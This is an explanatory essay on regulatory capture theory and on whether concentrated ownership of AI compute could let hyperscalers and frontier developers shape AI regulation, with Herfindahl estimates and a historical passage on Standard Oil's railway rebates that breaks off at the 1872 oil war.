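# Compute ownership and the capture of AI regulators

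## What regulatory capture is and how it is recognised

Advanced AI models depend on compute, meaning the specialised chips that train and run them and the data centres that house those chips. A few companies own most of this compute, and governments are now writing rules for some of them. Could owning a scarce input allow those companies to shape the rules?

Economists and political scientists have studied regulatory capture for decades, mostly in older industries such as railways, airlines and oil. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, define it as regulation moving repeatedly away from the public interest and towards the interest of the industry it covers, where the industry both intended this and acted to bring it about. A rule that merely happens to suit an industry therefore does not count. The movement can happen in the text of a law or in the way an agency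 applies it. People often use the phrase more loosely, for any rule that turned out badly or any official who seems friendly with an industry.

Capture can add rules or remove them. A licensing scheme would keep smaller rivals out if only the largest frontier developers (the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind) could afford to comply. Scholars in the mid-twentieth century worried mainly about such barriers. Carpenter and Moss use the term "corrosive capture" for the opposite case, in which firms get a rule weakened, delayed or left unenforced to avoid the cost of obeying it. They think most complaints about capture in recent decades concern the corrosive kind. One of their examples is preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. In the 1990s and early 2000s, two federal banking agencies ruled that state mortgage laws did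 not apply to the banks they supervised.

The difference affects which remedy makes sense. Abolishing a captured licensing scheme lets rivals in, but if firms have already weakened a rule they wanted gone, repeal gives them the rest of what they wanted. Carpenter and Moss also insist that capture comes in degrees, and that when it is weak the public is still better off with the compromised rule than with none.

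### Why a small group can beat a large one

The modern theory starts with George Stigler's *The theory of economic regulation* (1971). Many economists then saw regulation as a remedy for market failures such as monopoly. Stigler argued that as a rule "regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit. Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that he never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article, though readers have associated him with it ever since.

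His argument depends on who finds it worthwhile to organise. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a rule is worth $2 billion to five firms and costs 100 million people $22 each. The public loses $2.2 billion, so the country is $200 million poorer overall. Well-informed voters would reject the rule in a referendum, but such rules are not put to referendums. Someone who wants to stop it has to discover that it exists, work out what it costs and press a representative about it. Most people value an evening's work at more than the $22 they would save, and the effort will fail unless many others do the same.

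Each of the five firms, meanwhile, stands to gain $400 million. If the campaign for the rule costs $50 million, any one of them would come out far ahead even if it paid the whole bill. If the same $2 billion were spread over 5,000 small firms, each would gain only $400,000. None could sensibly fund the campaign alone, and each would like someone else to pay, which economists call the free-rider problem. Stigler suggested, only as a plausible conjecture, that a more concentrated industry can for this reason put more resources into getting legislation.

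A legislator who turns down ten large industries makes ten well-funded enemies. Most of the people who benefit from those refusals never notice, so they don't form a coalition that could keep the legislator in office.

Stigler also asked why industries so often seek rules when they could seek money. His example was the American quota on oil imports, which added $5 billion or more a year to the cost of petroleum products. He supposed that $2.5 billion in cash would have pleased the industry just as much. But every new refiner would have claimed a share of the cash, whereas a quota could go to existing refiners. He concluded that any industry with enough political power will try to control who may enter it. He also expected industries to ask for direct subsidies, help against substitute products, and official price-fixing.

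Stigler's evidence was much stronger for trucking than for occupational licensing. By the early 1930s every American state limited the size and weight of trucks, which were taking short-haul freight from the railways. Stigler found looser limits in states with many farm trucks, with good roads, and with long average rail hauls, where trucks threatened the railways less. Those three factors accounted for about half of the variation between states in the limits for four-wheel trucks, and about a quarter for six-wheel trucks. The railways' influence was clear in Texas and Louisiana. A truck that served two or more railway stations could carry 7,000 pounds there, while a truck that served only one, and so did not compete with the railway, could carry 14,000. In his study of occupational licensing, he reported that more than half of the estimated effects were statistically insignificant.

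Stigler's method is the more serious problem. He told researchers to infer a law's purpose from its effects, by looking at who gained. Carpenter and Moss reject this, citing the economist Roger Noll's warning that every regulation moves income around, so anyone who looks for winners will find some. A piece in ProMarket, published online by the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, also criticised Stigler for treating regulators as either wholly subservient to business or wholly untouched by it.

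### Why the industry does not win everything

Sam Peltzman, a colleague of Stigler's at Chicago, took up the all-or-nothing problem in *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation* (1976). The paper describes a regulator who wants political support and can get it from both consumers and the industry. Support, M, falls as the price consumers pay, p, rises, and grows as the industry's profit, π, rises. The regulator therefore picks the price that maximises M(p, π), given that profit itself depends on the price.

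In an invented market, customers would buy 100 units of a product if it were free, and one fewer for every dollar added to the price. Each unit costs $20 to make. Competition would push the price down to $20 and leave no profit, while an unregulated monopolist would charge $60 and earn $1,600. Now suppose a regulator sets the price, gaining one unit of support for every dollar of the firm's profit and losing 20 for every dollar of the price. Cutting the price from $60 to $59 reduces profit by only $1, so the regulator loses one unit of support from the firm and gains 20 from consumers. The regulator keeps cutting until the price reaches $50, where the firm earns $1,500 and a further $1 cut would lose more support than it gained. If consumers objected twice as strongly to higher prices, the price would settle at $40.

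Peltzman's general condition is −M_p = M_π × f_p. The left side is the support lost through a small price rise. The right side is the extra profit from the rise, f_p, multiplied by the support each dollar of profit brings, M_π. As long as higher prices lose any support, f_p must be positive, so the price stays below the monopoly price. As long as some profit still gains more support than the higher price loses, the price stays above the competitive level, so consumers and producers each get part of what they want. Peltzman added that a regulator can also split the groups, for example by giving some consumers a subsidised price at the expense of the rest.

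When an industry's costs fall or demand grows, there is more to share out, and a regulator of this kind will let profits rise while also bringing prices down. High profits in a regulated industry are therefore poor evidence that its regulator is captured. Peltzman also expected fast-growing industries to attract regulation, because they give a regulator more to hand out. He mentioned electricity and telephones in the early twentieth century, but called the pattern suggestive and said it needed a systematic test.

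### What the regulator does not know

Stigler and Peltzman said little about where a regulator gets its facts. For AI, this may matter more than anything else in the theory, because developers know much about their models and costs that outsiders don't. Laffont and Tirole built a model around this gap in knowledge in *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (working paper 1988, journal article 1991). The model has three players: a firm, an agency that monitors it, and Congress, which sets the terms for both.

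The firm has either low or high underlying costs, and only the firm knows which. It can reduce its costs further through effort that outsiders can't observe. Congress covers the costs and pays a fee on top, which has to be large enough to keep even a high-cost firm going. A low-cost firm can therefore pose as a high-cost firm, reach the same cost figure with less effort, and keep the fee. Its gain is a rent, meaning income above what is needed to keep a resource in its present use.

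Suppose an effort of size e costs the firm's managers e²/2, in millions of dollars, and Congress expects an effort of 5 from a high-cost firm. The fee must then be $12.5 million. A low-cost firm that starts with a cost advantage of 2 can reach the same cost with an effort of only 3, which costs it $4.5 million. If it hides its advantage, it gains the $8 million difference.

Congress therefore employs an agency with the time and expertise to investigate. The agency may find proof of the firm's true costs, or it may find nothing. It cannot forge proof, but it can hide what it finds and report that it found nothing. If Congress sees proof that costs are low, it lowers the fee and the firm loses the $8 million, so the firm would pay up to that amount for the agency's silence.

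However, favours are worth less to the agency than they cost the firm. A lavish dinner is worth less to an official than the same sum in cash, and an outright bribe carries the risk of prosecution. Suppose the firm must spend $2 to deliver a favour worth $1. Then the best offer it can make is worth $4 million to the agency. In Laffont and Tirole's model, Congress prevents collusion by making the reward for producing the proof at least as large as the favour, so here it must pay the agency at least $4 million more for the proof than for reporting nothing.

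That premium comes out of taxes, so Congress also has a reason to reduce the value of the low-cost firm's secret. It can do this by requiring less effort from high-cost firms, with a contract closer to simple reimbursement of costs. Lowering the required effort from 5 to 4 reduces the secret's value from $8 million to $6 million. This protection makes high-cost firms less efficient.

If the low-cost firm's hidden advantage rises to 3 and Congress still asks for an effort of 5, the secret is worth $10.5 million to the firm, and the regulator's reward for honest reporting must be $5.25 million. The model therefore predicts that the stakes of capture grow with the firm's private information. An AI developer would gain little from its regulator's silence if the regulator could easily check its claims, but a lot if only the developer knew what its models could do or what its compute really cost.

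In the model, Congress wants only the public good, which Laffont and Tirole themselves call an oversimplification. Congress also always pays enough to prevent bribes, so the model can't be used to estimate how common capture is. The model does imply that a regulator that doesn't know much can be very useful to a firm even if it is perfectly honest, because when the agency's search turns up nothing, the low-cost firm keeps its rent without having to influence anybody.

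### Mixed motives

Laffont and Tirole found that when the public can't do without a product whose manufacture causes pollution, the firm making it earns more if environmentalists are better organised. Environmentalists want lower output, and in the model output is lower when Congress is badly informed. The firm also wants Congress badly informed, because that is how it earns its rent. The two groups therefore want the same thing even though they have no liking for each other.

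Bruce Yandle had already named this kind of alliance in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), which drew on his time as a government economist and on the American laws that banned alcohol or its sale on Sundays. Baptists supported such laws because they thought alcohol was evil, and the laws raised bootleggers' incomes, according to a book review from the Independent Institute, a libertarian think tank. The Baptists give politicians a respectable public reason for a vote that pleases both groups. In a passage reproduced on the economics blog Cafe Hayek, Yandle wrote that industry and labour want protection from competition and technological change, and that a carefully built regulation can provide it while citizens believe that it serves only the public. By the time of *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999), other scholars had applied the idea to subjects as different as antitrust and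 the North American Free Trade Agreement.

In AI, people who fear dangerous models and a company that fears cheap competitors might support the same licensing law. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) argues that the benefits of badly designed technology rules go to a few large firms while the costs are spread thinly across everyone else, so companies such as Google and Facebook are likely to shape the rules meant to restrain them. It recommends leaving AI mostly to general law on fraud, contracts and injury. The argument about capture is Stigler's and is persuasive, but it doesn't as easily justify relying on general law, because a company can also use its influence to prevent new rules. A company's self-interested support for a law also doesn't show that the law is bad, since the people who support it out of concern about harm may be right.

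In the accounts so far, firms go to politicians for favours. Fred McChesney (1987), in *Rent extraction and rent creation in the economic theory of regulation*, stressed that groups also organise to avoid losses that government might impose on them. A politician can threaten an industry with a costly measure and then accept support for dropping it. A review of McChesney's later book, also from the Independent Institute, gives as examples threats to cut prices in a regulated industry or to withdraw a firm's licence to operate. It also repeats his comparison of such politicians to the mud farmers in William Faulkner's fiction, who kept a road muddy so that trapped travellers would have to pay them.

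Rent extraction and the buying of favours look much the same from the outside, because in both cases a company gives money and a bill changes. One way to tell them apart is to compare the company's position afterwards with its position before anyone proposed the bill. Suppose a legislator proposes a tax that would cost a company $500 million, the company spends $20 million on campaigns, and the legislator drops the tax. The company is $20 million worse off than before the proposal, which suggests rent extraction. The outcome may still be bad for the public, particularly if the tax was a good idea.

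### Four channels of influence

Money is the most visible channel of capture, including lobbying and campaign spending. Laffont and Tirole thought outright bribes uncommon and gave more weight to indirect payments, such as contributions to the few elected politicians who have power over an agency. Money also pays for lawyers, and Carpenter and Moss point to models in which a well-meaning regulator backs off because it fears political or legal retaliation.

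A firm may not need to offer a regulator anything if the regulator knows only what the firm tells it, because the firm can then shape a decision by choosing what to disclose.

Dependence arises when the state needs a firm's revenue, investment or services. Laffont and Tirole touch on this when they mention the votes and lobbying of employees, suppliers and the towns where a company has its plants. The firm often does not need to make explicit threats, because an official in a county that depends on taxes from one data centre already knows what would happen if it closed. Ownership of a scarce input affects this channel more directly than the other three.

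The last channel is staff who move between the regulator and the industry. In *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture*, De Chiara and Schwarz (2023) argue that a firm might prefer promising a regulator a future job to paying a secret bribe because hiring is public. When a former official gets a good position, current officials can see that the firm rewards leniency, which a hidden payment wouldn't show them. They also find that allowing or forbidding such moves according to what the regulator reported usually works better than a blanket ban. These results come from a mathematical model, which shows how the channel could work but not how often it does. Even without the promise of a job, regulators who mix with an industry for long enough may come to see its problems the way people in the industry do. Carpenter and Moss discuss this as cultural capture and admit that it is hard to prove.

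### A test for capture

An open channel shows only that influence was possible. To establish capture, Carpenter and Moss require three things. The investigator must set out what the public interest required, in a form that others could challenge and disprove. Policy must have shifted away from that interest and towards what the industry wanted. And the industry must have acted deliberately and effectively enough to have plausibly caused a good part of the shift.

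Few claims of capture meet this standard, and some famous ones do not. In 1892 the corporate lawyer Richard Olney, soon to be attorney general, wrote to a railway president advising him not to seek repeal of the law that created the Interstate Commerce Commission, the federal railway regulator. Olney predicted that the commission would increasingly take the railways' view as it aged. Carpenter and Moss observe that the letter, which writers have quoted ever since as proof of capture, proves only what one man with a stake in the outcome expected.

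Carpenter and Moss consider the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled entry to the American airline business, perhaps the nearest thing to a complete case of capture. Stigler had noted that the board had not allowed any new trunk airlines since its creation in 1938. Even here, they say, nobody has properly shown that the airlines' own actions produced the policy.

A standard this strict will miss some real cases, especially where influence leaves no paper trail, but they accept that because they think false alarms are currently the more common mistake. The standard also requires a view of the public interest, which is harder to establish in a new field like AI, where informed people still disagree about what good rules would look like.

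Lobbying alone doesn't meet the test for capture. Suppose a state legislature plans to make AI developers report serious incidents within 15 days, developers lobby against the bill, and the final law allows 90 days. The lobbying is evidence of action and intent, but someone alleging capture would still have to explain why the public needed reports within 15 days, perhaps because other developers could then fix the same fault in time. They would also have to connect the lobbying to the change, for instance with a company's draft that reappears in the final text, or with testimony from the legislators who moved the deadline. If the agency due to receive the reports had already warned that it couldn't process them in 15 days, the legislature might have chosen 90 days without any lobbying.

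## Who owns AI compute and what that ownership can buy

Stigler's theory of regulation starts with a few firms that each have a lot at stake. In AI, the number of such firms depends on which part of the supply chain one counts.

AI compute depends on a long supply chain. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all of the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits on silicon. Factories, mostly in Taiwan, use those machines to make processors designed by companies such as Nvidia. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC then does most of the advanced packaging, which joins a processor to fast memory to make an accelerator, the kind of chip AI runs on. Cloud companies install accelerators in data centres and rent them out. Developers use them to train models and then to run the finished models for customers, a step called inference.

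Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, measured concentration in most of these layers with the Herfindahl index, using data as of July 2026. The index is the sum of the squares of each participant's percentage share, so four equal firms score 2,500 and a monopolist scores 10,000. The 2023 American merger guidelines treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated, whereas the 2010 version set the line at 2,500.

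| Layer | Largest share | Herfindahl index |
|---|---|---|
| Use of frontier models | 19% (one firm) | about 1,150 |
| Cloud infrastructure | 63% (three firms) | 1,410 |
| Chip design software | 74% (three firms) | 2,030 |
| High-bandwidth memory | about 57% (one firm) | 4,174 |
| Advanced packaging | 90% (TSMC) | 8,100 |
| Extreme-ultraviolet lithography | 100% (ASML) | about 10,000 |
| Gallium, a metal used in chips | 99% (China) | 9,804 |

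For accelerators, Akimitsu gives only the leading firm's share, 86%. Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* puts Nvidia's share lower, at 65.5% of the computing power shipped in the last quarter of 2025, in a count that includes Google's and Amazon's own chips. Adding the squares of the shares in that count gives a concentration index of about 4,800, close to the index for memory.

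Akimitsu concludes that concentration increases further upstream from the models, which get most of the public attention. This is broadly right, but the figures for minerals treat each country as one participant, while those for chips and cloud services count companies. This choice can change the result greatly. The index for organisations that produce frontier models is around 500 by company and above 5,000 by country. There is no index for electricity, although access to it may determine who can build a data centre at all.

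The most concentrated layers are also hard for American antitrust authorities to reach, because they are abroad or controlled by a state. Akimitsu expects governments to deal with them through export controls and industrial policy instead.

A supplier can do harm by raising its price or by cutting off supply. Akimitsu points out that a price rise increases the cost of the final product in proportion to the input's share of that cost. If gallium made up 0.1% of the cost of a chip, doubling its price would add only 0.1%, so losing the supply would hurt a chipmaker much more. Compute is a far larger share of an AI developer's costs. If it made up 60% of them, a 30% rise in rental prices would add 18%. The owner of a data centre therefore has both kinds of power over a developer that rents from it.

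### Owners and renters

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI, estimates that five hyperscalers (Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. A shorter Epoch AI post gave lower figures, with their share rising from about 60% to about two-thirds. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), Google alone owned roughly a quarter of the total, equivalent to 5 million Nvidia H100 chips. Chinese companies together owned just over 5%, not counting smuggled chips or capacity they rent abroad.

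These are estimates, and some rest on little evidence. Nvidia disclosed that slightly over half of its data-centre revenue in the quarter ending in January 2026 came from hyperscalers, but it did not give each company's share. Epoch AI divided the total among them using analysts' figures and the companies' capital spending. Epoch also converts every chip into H100 equivalents using its rated speed, which can differ from its speed in use.

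Owning chips and using them are separate things. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) states that cloud partners own virtually all of the compute that OpenAI and Anthropic use. For the end of 2025, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives these median estimates of use, in H100-equivalents:

| Developer | Compute used | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
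| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

The five developers' totals add up to about 6.1 million chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) gives a main estimate of 16 million chips running at that time, which would put the five developers' share at 38%. If chips take six months to install instead of three, only about 12 million were running and their share is around half. Meta and Google use much of the rest to choose the posts and advertisements people see. Smaller developers, and companies running models that anyone can download, probably account for a good part of what remains.

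The companies that rent compute have been catching up. Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts Anthropic's bill for compute and infrastructure at just under $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million for all of 2023. OpenAI's spending has grown about threefold a year. In a deliberately simple projection by Epoch AI, the two companies start with 20% of the world's compute and grow a third faster than the total, so their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. Dylan Patel, founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, expects them to control most usable compute by 2028, according to *到2028年，全球大部分AI算力只属于两家公司*, an item from the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻.

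Even if that happens, somebody else will own most of the buildings and chips. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) counts more than $210 billion of capital spending by Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. The four expect to spend $720–740 billion over the full year, though some of that goes on warehouses and other things unrelated to AI.

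Owners and renters of compute are also getting harder to tell apart. In 2026 xAI agreed to rent its entire Colossus 1 data centre and part of a second one to Anthropic, a direct rival, for up to $15 billion a year. Google has started selling its own chips, called TPUs, to outside customers.

Anthropic rents compute, and in 2025 it was probably in a weaker position than its suppliers. It reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud compute that year, about 50% more than its $4.5 billion in revenue, so it needed investors' money to pay them. By the end of July 2026, its revenue was reportedly running at $65 billion a year (Josh You and Lynette Bye, 2026, *An update on AI's most important number*). Some suppliers now have reason to worry about losing a customer. Two customers brought in 65% of the cloud company CoreWeave's revenue in early 2026, and Epoch AI thinks they were almost certainly Microsoft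 and OpenAI.

### A Herfindahl index for compute

Epoch's figures are good enough for a rough index of who owns AI compute. Google has about 25% and Meta about 11%, which leaves 35% for Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle. Suppose those three hold 17%, 12% and 6%. The index for the five is then:

25² + 11² + 17² + 12² + 6² = 625 + 121 + 289 + 144 + 36 = 1,215

Many smaller owners hold the other 29%, and even if there were only six, all the same size, they would add just 140 points. The guess about Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle does not affect the result much either. Splitting their combined share equally gives 1,154 for the five hyperscalers. If Microsoft were as big as Google and Oracle had nothing, the figure would be 1,471. All of these are below 1,800.

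A firm with 90% of the market, roughly Standard Oil's share of American refining at its peak, would score at least 8,100 on the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index. By this measure, AI compute is far from a monopoly. The merger guidelines wouldn't restrain the hyperscalers' growth anyway, because the guidelines apply when companies combine, and the hyperscalers have grown mostly by buying chips.

The index is more useful for judging competition than political influence. Five companies that compete hard for customers can still lobby together against a rule that would cost all of them money. If they did, legislators would face a bloc with 71% of the world's compute, which would score 5,041 (71²) on the index if counted as one company. The five won't agree on everything, since their businesses differ. Meta, for example, has had no cloud business to protect.

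Long contracts also make ownership a misleading measure of available compute. Suppose a cloud company owns 20% of the world's compute and has promised three-quarters of it to one developer for five years. The index still counts the full 20%, but only 5% is available to a new developer. Such contracts have become very large. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites a report by the news site The Information that Anthropic's compute deals total $517 billion, and compares this with a figure of $750 billion for OpenAI.

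Microsoft is a large shareholder in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google have both invested in Anthropic. Cloud companies also take a share of the revenue when they sell a developer's models on their platforms, and these fees reportedly cost Anthropic $360 million in 2025. Google therefore earns money from Anthropic's success while its own laboratory, DeepMind, competes with Anthropic. A compute owner with a stake in one developer may be reluctant to offer scarce chips to that developer's rivals. The Herfindahl index is calculated as if all these companies were independent, so it doesn't measure these ties.

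### How scarcity turns into income

Suppose it costs $1.50 an hour to own and run a chip, including a normal return on the money invested. If the rental price is also $1.50, the owner earns no rent in the economist's sense. Then demand jumps, and because new data centres take a year or more to build, customers bid up the price of existing chips by 30% to $1.95. The extra 45 cents an hour is rent, which comes to $3.9 billion a year for an owner of a million chips in constant use.

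The costs are invented, but the 30% rise is realistic, since Epoch AI reports a rise of about that size in the first months of 2026. An owner collects the extra money only on chips it has not already rented out at a fixed price. A developer that signed a three-year contract at $1.50 before the rise keeps the 45 cents. Holding a claim on scarce chips can therefore be as good as owning them, at least until the contract expires.

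Chip designers take a share too. SemiAnalysis estimates that Google's latest chips cost 44% less per hour to own and run than Nvidia chips of similar speed. Part of that gap is presumably Nvidia's profit, which Google avoids by designing its own chips.

The economists Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra argue that the market for the most advanced models is likely to become very concentrated. A developer pays to train a model once, however many customers it has. If a model costs $1 billion to train, a developer with 100 million customers has to recover $10 from each, while one with 10 million has to recover $100. The larger developer can charge less or put more into its next model, and either will bring in more customers.

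Data makes this worse for latecomers because many websites now stop AI companies from collecting their text, according to *AI monopolies*, Economic Policy's summary of a study by Korinek and Vipra. Korinek and Vipra also expect developers to combine with suppliers of chips and data, and with companies that sell AI products to consumers. They warn of regulatory capture, in which AI monopolies would be powerful enough to steer both regulation and deregulation to their own benefit. They propose, among other measures, close antitrust scrutiny of such combinations and, as AI comes to resemble an essential service like electricity, a duty not to discriminate between customers.

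The market for models does not look like that yet. Akimitsu's index for model use is only about 1,150. However, the data come from OpenRouter, a service that lets software developers switch between models, so its customers are unusually willing to change supplier. The data also miss most of the roughly one billion people who use OpenAI's products. Revenue fits Korinek and Vipra's argument better. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue rose from $30 billion a year at the start of 2026 to $105 billion a year in August.

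### From compute to influence

Compute brings in a lot of money. Amazon's cloud division made an operating profit of $17.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to 王 (2026), *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. A $100 million political campaign would use up about half a day of that profit. These companies were rich enough to pay for lobbyists before the AI boom, but they now have more to lose. A rule that delayed new data centres by a year would hold up hundreds of billions of dollars of investment.

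Information may be the more important channel. OpenAI is the only frontier developer that has published its total computing capacity over time. Epoch had to base its estimate for Anthropic mainly on a leaked memo in which OpenAI estimated its rival's capacity. Epoch's estimate for Google DeepMind ranges from 1 million to 2.5 million H100-equivalents. If full-time specialists can't estimate capacity more precisely, a legislator's staff will probably have to ask the company. In Laffont and Tirole's model, capture is most valuable to a firm in this situation.

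Compute also affects who can test a model independently. Running a very large model on 1,000 rented chips for a month, at $2 an hour each, costs about $1.4 million. A government can easily afford that, but many university departments can't. Checking a claim about how a company trained its model can cost far more, because the tester may have to train several models to compare them. Marciniak (2026) warns in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* that researchers without industrial-scale compute may be unable to reproduce or challenge companies' claims about frontier systems.

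Cloud companies often give universities free computing time. Marciniak thinks that researchers' dependence on these gifts may steer their work towards topics that suit the provider's platform. The argument is plausible, but Marciniak bases it on a review of other people's work and did not measure how often this happens. Outside testers also need the developer's permission to test a private model, so paying for their chips would solve only part of the problem.

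Governments depend on AI companies because the companies invest so much. Epoch AI expected spending on AI chips and data centres to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026, or about 3% of American GDP. A government that wants economic growth before the next election has a reason to avoid upsetting the companies making these investments. Marciniak notes that a few big buyers of electricity can affect how a region plans its grid while remaining free to build somewhere else.

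Researchers who want to work on the largest models have to join organizations that have the chips. When Meta was recruiting in 2025, Mark Zuckerberg promised "by far the greatest compute per researcher" along with very high pay. A public agency can raise its salaries, with some difficulty, but it is unlikely to match that much compute. Its technical staff therefore have a reason besides money to stay on good terms with possible future employers.

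### Will compute stay scarce?

All of this assumes that compute remains hard to get. There are good reasons to doubt that it will, including how quickly developers learn to do more with less. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., December 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a model that costs $140 million to train today would cost about $23 million in a year and $4 million in two.

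Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that algorithmic progress has accounted for most of the recent growth in what models can do. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and outsiders have usually overestimated the compute involved.

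If an H100 performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a training run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 70 million chip-hours. At $2 per chip-hour, the run would cost around $140 million. The fleet that Epoch attributes to Anthropic at the end of 2025 could complete it in under three days.

Developers use many of their chips for experiments that lead up to the final training run, and many more for serving customers. OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between research and inference in 2025. An outsider with $140 million could rent enough chips for a frontier-sized training run but would lack the methods, which took a great many experiments to find. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. If secret methods matter more than outsiders realised, regulators know even less than one would infer from a chip count.

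Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, also threaten scarcity. Chinese open-weight models accounted for about 66% of the activity on OpenRouter in July 2026. Open-weight models make it harder for a developer such as OpenAI to charge a high price, and they let independent researchers test a model without asking permission. They weaken the owners of data centres much less, because free models also need chips and the big cloud companies rent out open-weight models alongside closed ones.

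Efficiency gains can also either lower or raise the demand for chips, depending on how much more customers use. Suppose a new method cuts the computing needed for each task to a sixth. If customers then run four times as many tasks, the demand for chips falls by a third. If they run ten times as many, it rises by two-thirds. Cheaper training can also raise demand, because developers then produce more and better models that people want to run.

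In 2026 the evidence has mostly supported this reply. The world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold (Li, *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*). Yet demand for inference appeared to be growing much faster than supply (Sevilla 2026, *Is a compute crunch coming?*). Microsoft's chief financial officer, Amy Hood, told analysts in October, "We still have demand that exceeds supply" (Chittum 2026, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*). The rise in rental prices is the most convincing sign, because companies have an interest in talking up demand, but customers don't pay 30% more for something they can easily get elsewhere.

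Chips also lose their value quickly. An oil company can profit from a good field for decades, but computing capacity worldwide has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Emberson in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. If that continued, an owner with 25% of the total who stopped buying would have less than 8% after a year and little more than 2% after two. Hyperscalers have to keep buying chips to maintain their share, which gives rivals a regular chance to overtake them but keeps out anyone who can't spend on that scale. Amazon alone plans to spend about $220 billion in 2026.

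The hyperscalers Amazon, Alphabet and Meta all spent more cash than they took in during the third quarter, and 王 cites a forecast by the rating agency S&P Global that six of the largest owners will have negative free operating cash flow in both 2026 and 2027. If customers spend less than expected, there could be more data centres than needed, and the rent would disappear. Companies with another source of income, such as Google's advertising or Amazon's shops, would be best placed to survive and to buy the others' data centres cheaply. Ownership could then become more concentrated even though compute was no longer scarce.

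## Standard Oil, the railways and the pipelines, 1870–1914

John D. Rockefeller built the Standard Oil Company largely by buying rivals that could no longer compete. At the start of the 1870s it had about 4% of the American petroleum industry, which mostly turned crude oil into kerosene for lamps. Within the decade it had about 90%, according to *The Problem of Bigness* (Lamoreaux, 2019). Gilbert Holland Montague, an early historian of the company, put its 1878 share at 95%.

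Lamoreaux reports that much smaller plants could produce as cheaply as Standard's large refineries. Standard had no special technology and did not control the supply of crude, and new refiners kept entering the business. Refiners formed pools to limit competition, but when one collapsed in 1872, Rockefeller dismissed all such agreements as "ropes of sand".

Refining was therefore hard to monopolise, but transport was much easier, because three railway systems (the Pennsylvania, the Erie and the New York Central) carried the oil from western Pennsylvania to the Atlantic coast.

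The price of refined oil fell from about 25 cents a gallon to less than 10 cents during the 1870s, so consumers had little reason to complain. People at the time credited new oil fields rather than Standard for the drop. Lamoreaux finds that critics worried more about what Standard did to its competitors and what such a rich company could do in politics.

### The South Improvement contract

On 18 January 1872 the Pennsylvania Railroad signed a contract with the South Improvement Company, an association of leading refiners that included Rockefeller. The contract's text appears in the House of Representatives' *Proceedings in Relation to Trusts* (1888). The railway would charge everyone the same published rates, then give the company a rebate, or partial refund, on its members' oil. It would also pay the company an equal sum, called a drawback, on every barrel that anyone else shipped.

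A refiner in Cleveland had to bring crude in from the oil fields and send refined oil out to New York. If one barrel of crude made one barrel of refined oil (in practice it made less), the contract rates would have worked out like this:

| Per barrel | Outside refiner | Member |
|---|---|---|
| Oil fields to Cleveland | $0.80 | $0.80 |
| Cleveland to New York | $2.00 | $2.00 |
| Rebate | none | $0.90 |
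| Net cost of freight | $2.80 | $1.90 |
| Drawback paid to the South Improvement Company | $0.90 | none |
| Amount the railway keeps | $1.90 | $1.90 |

The railway would have kept $1.90 a barrel from either refiner, but the members would also have gained from their rivals' shipments. If members shipped 1,000 barrels and outsiders shipped 500, the drawbacks on the outsiders' oil would have come to $450. That would have cut the members' own freight cost to $1.45 a barrel, while the outsiders paid nearly twice as much.

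Outsiders couldn't bargain away their disadvantage, because if the railway gave one of them a discount, even secretly, it had to cut members' rates by the same amount. The railway also promised to send the company a daily copy of every waybill, showing the shipper, the recipient, the quantity of oil and the freight charge, so members would have known their rivals' customers. The contract offered the same rebates to anyone else with as much traffic and equal facilities, but no outsider was likely to qualify.

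In return, the company would divide the eastbound oil traffic among the railways, giving 45% to the Pennsylvania and 27.5% each to the Erie and the New York Central. Peter Watson, the company's president, defended the plan before a congressional committee that April, in testimony reprinted as *Extracts from the Testimony of Peter H. Watson*. He said the railways had carried oil at a loss throughout 1871 and that consumers would benefit from steadier prices. But in a telegram to a leading oil producer, he had asked producers to store their surplus and pump less, which Texas later required by law, so that crude could stay at $3.50 a barrel.

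The producers were furious. The freight rate to Cleveland jumped from 35 to 65 cents a barrel. Producers formed a union and refused to sell oil to the plan's members, and the railways revoked the contracts. Watson testified that nobody had done anything under the plan. The journalist Ida Tarbell told the story in her 1904 history of Standard, and The Observatory has published her chapter online as *The Oil War of 1872*.

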